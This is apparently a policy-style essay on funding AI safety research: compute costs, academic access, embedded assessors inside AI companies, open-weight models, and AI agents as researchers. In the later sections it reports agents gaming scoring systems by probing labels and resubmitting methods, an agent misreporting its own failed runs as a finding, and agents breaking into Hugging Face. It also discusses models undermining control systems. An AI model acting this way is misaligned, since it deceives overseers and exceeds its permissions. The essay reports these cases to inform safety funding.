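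Less favourable assumptions almost eliminate the benefit. In one variant, safety research is less productive, its findings only partly apply to stronger models, and it also speeds up capabilities. Holding safety's share at 14.5 per cent then lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent.

The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research is just as sensitive. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from there, however much customers could use. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers, from which Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 per cent.

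Evidence about demand for tokens also points toward capability research. Studies of how buyers respond to token prices suggest that the value of extra service falls much faster than Gan's baseline assumes. But these studies measure only short-run responses, and buyers may find more uses for cheap tokens over time.

Gan's advice to start early is also in tension with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable late in the period, when stronger models can help with the research. In the baseline, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. Increasing safety compute relative to customers' compute over time could make sense only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the period. It could well rise that much if AI takes over much of the research.

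### How does philanthropy compare?

Anthropic's published spending allows a rough estimate of what its safety compute costs. Gan reports from the registration statement that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that 60 per cent went to research, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025, and that 6 per cent of that went to safety:

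$5.56 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $200 million a quarter

That is about $800 million a year. The figure would be $670 million with a research share of 50 per cent and $1 billion with a share of 75 per cent. Since the 6 per cent comes from a single week, the real figure could be outside that range.

Open Philanthropy expected to spend $40 million through its 2025 call for safety research. That would have covered about 18 days of this spending, even if none of the money had gone to salaries. Epoch AI's $600,000 compute grant would have covered less than seven hours.

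Counting chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. If safety research used 3.6 per cent of all compute, as in the table above, its share was 36,000 chips. The $40 million in Open Philanthropy's call would rent 1,100 to 1,700 chips for a year at October 2026 prices of $2.74 to $3.99 an hour, so Anthropic's safety compute was about 20 to 30 times what the whole call could have bought.

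The total for all companies is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so each percentage point it gives to safety is worth $500 million. A one-point error in guessing that share would be more than 12 times the size of Open Philanthropy's call.

### Does company spending make outside money trivial?

Outside compute would make little difference if it did exactly the same work as Anthropic's. Adding the call's $40 million to Anthropic's $800 million would increase the total by 5 per cent and, by Gan's formula, make learning about 1.2 per cent faster. Even $1 billion a year, the minimum target for funders in the Apollo Research post, would only roughly match one company's safety compute. Persuading Anthropic to move one more percentage point of its research compute to safety would add about $130 million a year, over three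 times as much as the call.

But a company decides what its own safety teams study and publish. It has good reason to favour research that also improves its products, and less reason to look for results that would delay a launch or help a regulator. Independent researchers can study the questions companies neglect and check the company's claims, including the claim that 6 per cent of its research compute goes to safety. As companies do a larger share of the field's research, there are fewer independent researchers relative to the work that needs checking, so each of them may become more valuable.

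Both arguments can be right about different projects. A donor adds almost nothing by paying for an experiment that Anthropic would have run anyway, and outsiders can't match the company in research that requires training near-frontier models. But the value of an independent replication, such as the $30,000 or so fine-tuning study budgeted earlier, depends on whether people trust the result more because it came from outside, so the study would be just as useful if Anthropic spent ten times as much on compute.

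The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits. One per cent of Anthropic's compute is worth about $220 million a year at the second-quarter rate. That would be enough for about 3,700 researchers to each run two of those fine-tuning studies a year, so outside groups would probably run out of researchers long before compute.

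## Where do outside researchers get computing power, and what can money not buy?

For now, researchers outside the AI companies get their compute from a mix of university machines, public supercomputers, credits and grants. More money would increase the compute available from most of these sources. It would help much less when a researcher needs to examine an unreleased model, because companies don't sell that access.

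### How large is the academic gap?

In their April 2024 survey of 50 academics from 35 institutions, Khandelwal and colleagues also asked what hardware respondents could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Four GPUs running for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. That is enough for the reward-hacking study *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which used 242 GPU-hours, but only about a tenth of what was needed to train one model in the study of safety measures during pretraining.

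The machines were also awkward to use. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with the machines at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for a GPU, and 41 per cent could not combine several machines for a single job, which rules out work on large models. Supplies varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop graphics cards, while Switzerland's universities were soon to share 10,000 H100s.

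*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on this survey to describe what computing power academics have, alongside newer figures on money and output. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. Training compute for such models has been doubling about every five months, a rate that would make it 4,000 times larger after five years. Median research spending in American computing departments that grant PhDs rose by about 50 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Most of the latest year's growth went to the richest departments, with spending rising from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile and barely changing at the 25th.

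Academics have moved away from the topics that need the most compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified the top quarter by compute at the time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, industry alone built 16 and academia alone built one.

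The same shift appears in what academics write about. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 1.2 million papers across 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021. They found that a 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. The fall was steepest in language research, at 2.76 per cent for language modelling. Academics turned instead to models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the number of papers on Google's language model BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

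These are correlations, and academics may have left for other reasons, such as company salaries or a lack of interest in small improvements to well-explored methods. But *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports that AI researchers at a workshop said they steer their research toward what their machines can run.

This can hurt the field as a whole. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model whose success people first credited to its training objective. More controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less credit, but they took three years to appear. With a similar delay in safety research, companies could rely on a safeguard for years before anyone found out why it seemed to work.

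### Public supercomputers

The main American scheme is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines government computers with resources contributed from outside government. According to Allen and Taufer, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Trustworthy AI is only one of its goals, so safety research competes with other projects for its resources. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The rules for that version are still under discussion. The current award for ACCESS, an older programme that allocates time on national supercomputers, ends in 2027.

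Universities with the most resources also use the most time on shared national computing systems. Researchers at the leading research universities used about three-quarters of that time between 2014 and 2023.

The UK publishes clearer terms for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes. The Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and small and medium-sized organisations can get up to 20,000 over the same period. Larger projects can apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, a full Gateway award is worth about $40,000 and the largest possible award about $5.6 million.

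UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* and *AIRR compute opportunity*, which cover the Gateway route and the larger awards, specify that applicants receive no funding, so teams must pay salaries from other sources. The larger awards are also for scientific priorities such as materials, nuclear fusion and medicine. Safety is not listed, although "AI-driven research and scientific discovery" might be broad enough to include some of it. A safety team whose work does not fit these priorities could use the Gateway route, but its 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough to train only one or two of the small models in the pretraining study.

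Supply should grow, since the UK government has committed £1 billion to expanding the country's compute twenty-fold in five years, but more chips will not remove all the obstacles. Gil and Jha point out that applicants must describe their experiments in advance, while exploratory AI research changes direction as results come in. Shared queues also run jobs without regard to conference deadlines. Many academics therefore prefer a small cluster of their own, even though their graduate students then spend time repairing machines and updating software.

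### Compute for safety researchers

Several schemes set compute aside for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opened a free cluster for safety researchers in 2023. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which in 2025 awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million and can add cloud computing and model credits. CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's contribution, put the initial fund at over £15 million, plus up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. If the full £5 million were provided, compute would be about a quarter of the total, close to its share of the cost of the fine-tuning study budgeted earlier.

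Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. The institute strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person, and considers funding-only applications just in exceptional cases. Its latest call also covers nanotechnology and brain emulation, so only part of the support goes to safety.

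Nvidia has made by far the largest pledge, promising in October 2026 to provide $250 million in compute over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. At rental prices of $2.74 to $3.99 an hour for each H100, $50 million a year would pay for 1,400 to 2,100 of them running constantly. That is about 4 to 6 per cent of the earlier estimate for Anthropic's safety research, but each year's compute would be worth more than Open Philanthropy's whole 2025 call.

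Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) reports that most of the compute Nvidia has pledged is for the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that British cloud companies will supply it, but that Nvidia has not settled which ones or on what terms. The number of GPU-hours the pledge will buy therefore can't be known yet.

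| Source | Compute | Cash | Reserved for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway route | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | None | No |
| UK larger awards | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours in 6 or 12 months | None | No, mainly science |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Up to £5 million in credits across all projects | £50,000 to £1 million per grant | Yes |
| San Francisco and Berlin nodes | Local machines | Typically $30,000 to $100,000 | Partly |
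| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | None | Yes, on open-weight models |
| Nvidia pledge | About $50 million a year | None | Yes, on agents |

Even a pledge reserved for safety may partly support general AI research. BOLD and SOFAIR are fundamental AI laboratories, and UKRI says BOLD aims to find new approaches to AI that use fewer resources, are more open and better suit people's needs. Work on a more efficient learning method could count as both safety and capability research, as mixed projects inside companies do.

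The laboratories also show how support can lean towards compute. UKRI is initially giving each of them about £8 million, and Computer Weekly reports that they will also get public compute worth tens of millions of pounds. They would probably benefit more from spending extra money on researchers than on compute.

The same may be true of the whole Nvidia pledge. Fifty million dollars a year would cover compute for about 830 researchers, each running two of the $30,000 fine-tuning studies. Employing them at $200,000 each would cost $167 million, and the pledge contributes nothing toward salaries. Projects like *Deep Ignorance* would use up the compute much faster, since $50 million covers only about 105 contracts of that size. The pledge will therefore be most useful to teams that already have staff and want to train models from scratch.

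### Why a dollar of credits is worth less than a dollar

A team given $100,000 in cash can hire someone, rent chips or buy a machine. Credits can only be used to rent chips, usually from one seller at that seller's prices. In October 2026 Amazon listed an H100 at $6.88 an hour, so $100,000 in credits bought about 14,500 GPU-hours. The same hours cost $58,000 at Lambda or Runpod.

If the team uses four-fifths of its credits before they expire, it receives $46,400 worth of computing. If a researcher on $200,000 a year spends two weeks moving the team's software to Amazon, that costs $7,700 in salary and reduces the value of the gift to less than $39,000.

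Credits can't buy hardware either, which matters a great deal for steady use. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated in 2024 that owning a machine with eight A100s, an older data-centre chip, cost less than $200,000. Reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Credits are as good as cash to a team that would have bought the same computing anyway. If it already planned to spend $60,000 with Thinking Machines, $50,000 in credits frees $50,000 of its own money for salaries. Credits are therefore most useful to organisations that already have a budget. A new group with no money for staff would be better off with a much smaller sum in cash.

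### What cash cannot buy

Anyone can pay to send prompts to a closed model, but the company keeps the weights. Without them, a researcher cannot read the model's activations or train a sparse autoencoder on those activations. A researcher can fine-tune the model only if the company sells that service, and OpenAI is withdrawing its own.

Unreleased models are even harder to access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release misses some of the worst risks. Companies use new models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do damage there, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Safety also depends on the company's monitors and on how staff respond to warnings, and outsiders cannot learn about either by prompting the model. Apollo's example is an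 incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

Researchers also need a company's permission to see its training records, and may need permission to publish what they find. Gil and Jha describe academics who use company clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs through joint projects or internships but cannot always publish the work. Others take part-time jobs in industry for the same access and are often barred from publishing, which keeps their findings from the public.

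### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give selected outsiders some of this access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

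OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's plan for employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors in a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible.

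The four have different jobs. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can choose its own priorities within that run. It will have access to versions of the model saved during training, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring logs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

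Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December to check whether the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. They can read the unedited reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the compute and equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It must approve each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

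For these assessors, compute is no longer the main expense. Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two years of work, or $400,000 at $200,000 per person per year. At the same rate, METR's six people at Anthropic would cost $1.2 million for a full year. A donor can pay for assessors like these, but they can do the work only if the company lets them in.

### Can assessors who depend on a company stay independent?

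METR also gets free model access and tokens from AI companies for its public tests. The tokens could be worth a lot, since six runs of ten models on the 100 forty-hour tasks costed earlier would cost about $860,000. If a company withdrew its tokens over a bad result, donors could pay for replacements, but they could not buy access to an unreleased model or a training log. Control over that access therefore gives companies more influence than free tokens do. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to phrase criticism gently, even if it takes no money from the company.

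Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. When a client might one day buy a company, the company has more at stake in the relationship than a nonprofit would.

The agreements contain real safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce will report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee.

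These terms make it hard for OpenAI to suppress an assessment, but they do less to expand what the assessors can examine. METR's first assessment covers one training run. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, even though Apollo identifies internal use as a source of some of the worst risks. The public would therefore not hear about a dangerous flaw that Transluce found in such a model, although the committee would.

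The assessments should still be useful, because a partial report with known gaps is better evidence than the company's word alone. But a clean result covers only what the assessors saw. Outside funding helps even when it buys no compute, because assessors whose salaries come from donors can turn down bad terms, or publish awkward findings and survive the loss of access.

### Do open-weight models close the gap?

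Researchers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. They can read its activations, retrain it and publish whatever they find, and others can repeat the work on the same model. How useful this is depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

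A three-month lag is shorter than many safety studies. It matters little to a researcher studying how fine-tuning produces bad behaviour, or whether a monitor can catch it, but much more to one testing whether the newest model can break into a network. The estimates compare open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind companies' unreleased models is longer.

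Researchers need hardware to run a downloaded model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes if each takes one byte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 35 of them, which cost about $140 an hour. The typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs. A full Gateway award could keep the model running for about 12 days. Researchers can avoid needing their own hardware by paying for hosted services such as Thinking Machines, so money can solve this part of the problem completely.

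Open weights do not come with the company's training records or usage logs. A study of Kimi also cannot establish that Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra has the same fault, however similar the models are. Researchers can therefore use open-weight models to find out how a problem works and to develop tests, but they still need access to a particular company's product to determine whether it is safe.

Many researchers have to use even smaller models that fit on a few GPUs. Some results from such models carry over to larger ones. Anthropic's researchers first used sparse autoencoders to extract recognisable features from a model with a single layer. Many people doubted the method would work on a full-sized model, but eight months later *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that it had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only Anthropic could run this test, because only it had Claude's weights.

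*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found emergent misalignment consistently only in very large models, so small models gave the wrong impression of it. When a method works on a small model, someone has a reason to try it on a larger one, but nobody has that reason when a danger doesn't appear in a small model. Funders should therefore be more willing to pay for a large-model check when the small-model result is reassuring.

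## Can donors buy safety research by paying for AI labour?

So far, compute has been equipment for human researchers. If AI agents can do research themselves, spending on compute also buys labour. An organisation that can't find suitable people could then rent agents by the hour, and its constraint would be money rather than people.

### How agents change the marginal test

One of the invented teams in the first section had five researchers, eight units of compute and an output of 15, which only a sixth researcher could raise. Agents add a second kind of labour:

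*Y* = 3 × min(*H* + *A*, *C*)

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the number of researchers whose work the agents can do, and *C* is the compute for experiments. Suppose $200,000 a year buys agents that do the work of two researchers. Labour rises from five to seven and output from 15 to 21, without any hiring. A second $200,000 raises labour to nine, but output stops at 24 because the team has only eight units of compute. Money can also buy the extra chips it then needs, so the team has gone from being talent-constrained to being funding-constrained.

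All of this assumes that agents can do what a sixth researcher would have done.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested that assumption in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people. It labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from them. The researcher's job is to find a training method that makes the larger model, the student, better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

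score = (student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, each with its own workspace, a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. After 800 agent-hours they scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour. However, the agents could invent new methods, which the researchers had not tried to do.

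The agents' methods did not all work on other tasks. The best one, found on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's commercial training system, as they report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained half a point, which could have been noise. The researchers suspect that asking the larger model only for one-word choices failed to draw out what it knew. This was the study's only trial at commercial scale, and a single method is weak evidence either way.

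A follow-up paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, another model checked its code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

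For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of these faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, for three of the seven faults, no human idea reduced the fault while leaving the model's general abilities intact.

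The follow-up also came closer to commercial scale. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Even so, the result is much more encouraging than the half-point gain in the first study.

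### What does an agent-hour cost?

A researcher who costs $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $100 an hour.

| | Cost per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, first study | $22 | Model use and training |
| Agents, second study | $4 | Model use only |
| The same agents with one GPU each | about $8 | Model use and chip rental |
| Researcher in earlier examples | $100 | Employment |
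| Researchers in the second study | $150 | Pay |

Chen and colleagues compare $4 with $150, which makes a researcher look 37 times as expensive as an agent. Renting a chip for every agent, at the earlier H100 price of $3.99, roughly halves that ratio. (The study used H200s, which usually cost more.)

An hour is also a poor unit for comparing people with agents. In the first study, two people working eight-hour days for a week cost about $11,200 at $100 an hour. The agents cost more, at $18,000, but scored four times as high. In the second study, the agents were cheaper. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $260 at $8 an hour each, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

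People also had to choose the tests, build the scoring system and look for cheating. If the second study's three authors each spent three months on it, their time cost $150,000 at the usual salary. Ten full runs by five agents would have cost about $19,000, so a donor who budgeted only for agents would have covered about a ninth of the project. The next team should need much less human time, because the set-up is reusable and Anthropic has released the code for both studies.

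### A $160 million grant

The largest philanthropic bet on AI labour so far is Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how models learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported Resolution's launch in June under its first name, Sequent. Coefficient Giving approved the $160 million grant, its largest for AI safety, after the launch (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

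Resolution says $108 million of this is a base grant, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs. The money will pay for staff, for tokens and for GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Eighty people at $200,000 each would cost $16 million a year, so the base grant alone could pay them for almost seven years. Resolution intends to pay well above nonprofit norms, but even at $400,000 each, the base grant would cover them for more than three years. Resolution could therefore also spend a great deal on compute.

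In its launch post, Resolution said it was investing heavily in automation and expected most of its impact to come from successful automation, which would take a lot of tokens. It wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if it could show that agents can pursue many lines of research at once. A nonprofit of 80 people could hardly spend $1 billion on salaries, but it could spend that much running useful agents. AI labour could therefore greatly increase the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can spend well.

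Both the funder and the nonprofit think people are still scarce. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one obstacle to spending the available money, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

### Who chooses the question?

In both Anthropic experiments, people chose the problem and supplied a score for the agents to improve. Otherwise, the agents needed little direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. In the first study, giving each agent a different vague starting point helped a lot, but a fixed workflow made them do worse. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth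 trying, by trying a very large number of ideas.

Trying many ideas works only if something can sort the good from the bad. Resolution points out that research also requires deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. People learn to make these choices through years of practice and mentoring, and the paper's view is that current models have not learned to make them as well as the best researchers.

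Epoch AI's tests give some idea of how large this difference is. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in November and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but that none of the six models met Epoch's staff standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings.

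*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from October that is especially relevant to safety research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A safety evaluator who accepted that report would have underestimated what the models could do.

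The result slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt, leaving only tasks that models still failed. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A draft that meets 82 per cent of the criteria can save time if a competent person finds and fixes the failures.

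### Who checks the results?

Finding and fixing mistakes uses the labour that agents are supposed to replace. Let *v* be the human time needed to check one researcher's worth of agent work, as a fraction of that researcher's time. The team's labour is then

*H* + *A* − *vA* = *H* + (1 − *v*)*A*

Suppose the team of five uses agents that do the work of two researchers. If *v* is a quarter, labour is 6.5 and output is 19.5, compared with 21 if no checking were needed. If *v* is 1, output stays at 15, so the spending on agents adds nothing. Five people can also check at most 5/*v* researchers' worth of agent work, which is 20 when *v* is a quarter, however much a donor gives.

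Resolution could reach such a ceiling. If it spent the whole conditional $52 million on agents at $22 an hour, it would get about 2.4 million agent-hours, roughly the number of hours 1,200 researchers work in a year. If checking each agent-hour took six minutes, checking them all would take 118 years of staff time, or a year and a half of full-time work for all 80 planned staff.

For problems with a clear score, *v* may be quite small. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They also had to handle cheating they had not predicted. One agent worked out the correct labels by changing single answers and checking whether its score rose. Another ignored the teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer. In the second study, a monitoring model detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents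 resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about work that has no clear score. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Even experts often get this wrong. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect, and produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

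Even correct papers can mislead when their evidence is combined. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is secretly pursuing aims of its own, and AI agents write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds of honesty by 2<sup>10</sup>, and the chance that the model is deceptive falls to 0.1 per cent. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33 per cent. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their assumptions, so paying for ten more papers from them might add almost no evidence.

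Chen and colleagues argue that their approach mostly avoids this problem because a benchmark decides whether a method works. This is a good defence for faults that have a benchmark. But they acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. Funding AI labour therefore makes good tests, and the people who can build them, more valuable.

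Resolution hopes that theory will provide another check, since agents' ideas would have to hold up in both proofs and experiments. Its proofs will describe simplified systems, so even a correct proof will need support from experiments.

### Experiments still need chips

Agents could try about 150 methods per fault because testing each one took half an hour on one GPU. Many safety questions need much longer experiments. Training a small model from scratch to test each of 150 ideas, as in the pretraining study described earlier, would cost about $3 million and take two and a half to three years on that study's 32 chips. Model use by five agents working for 48 hours would add less than $1,000.

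Extra agents would not help that project without extra chips. In the production function, agents have raised *A* above *C*, so each further unit of compute is worth more than before. Cheap AI labour could therefore mean the field needs more money, even if agents replaced every human researcher.

Running the experiments on small models would cost less but might give the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, though these ideas might work on more capable ones. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, so that researchers run only the most promising ones.

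### Turning compute into alignment progress

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks finding good uses for compute is central to alignment. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that models are becoming better aligned as they get more capable, but too slowly for the increasingly important work people give them. He doubts that one clever idea will fix this. He thinks the field needs ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intentions through many rounds of experiments.

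If Barak is right, compute is valuable only once someone has a method that improves with more of it. Capability researchers have had such methods for years. Wen and colleagues say their agents turn compute into alignment progress, and the agents did so on one well-defined problem. Donors who want similar progress on other problems may get more from paying people to develop methods that improve with compute than from buying large amounts of compute for methods that don't.

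Barak also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough for people to hand alignment over to them. AI can help with the experiments but will not be a "magic bullet". The field also cannot wait for AI to solve alignment, because people will meanwhile keep using it for higher-stakes work, including research on making it more capable.

### Will AI companies do this anyway?

Anthropic ran both experiments and has a strong reason to continue. It argues that safety research will have to use automation to keep up as AI begins to build itself. It can also use its own models before anyone else and doesn't pay the public price for them. By the same rough method as the earlier estimate of its safety spending, the 12 per cent of research compute that went to AI-run research in July is worth $400 million a quarter, so Resolution's whole grant would cover about five weeks of it. Much of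 that research was probably about capabilities, but a company that already runs agents on this scale can easily assign some of them to safety research.

The case for safety research outside AI companies depends on what research the companies choose to do. Resolution considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because it believes that most company safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves harder than people hope. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced $7.5 million for AISI's Alignment Project and wrote that no single organisation can ensure that very capable AI is safe.

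Donors would probably gain little by paying agents to improve scores on public safety benchmarks, since Anthropic already does this and has published its tools. Theory and independent tests are better candidates for funding, but outside groups may have to do this work with weaker agents. Resolution expects companies to hold back some of their best models for long periods and share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security.

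### Spend now or wait for better models?

AI labour gets cheaper quickly, so a group that waits can buy more of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Gundlach and colleagues measured prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, 1,000 agent-hours that cost $22,000 now would cost $2,200 to $4,400 next year. Waiting would then be the better choice unless a year's delay reduced the research's value by more than 80 to 90 per cent.

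That calculation overstates the case for waiting. Part of the $22 pays for chips, whose rental prices have sometimes risen. A group that always uses the newest models may not save anything, because the cost of running the leading models rose over the same period. Research can also lose nearly all its value in a year if companies have to decide before then whether a model is safe to use.

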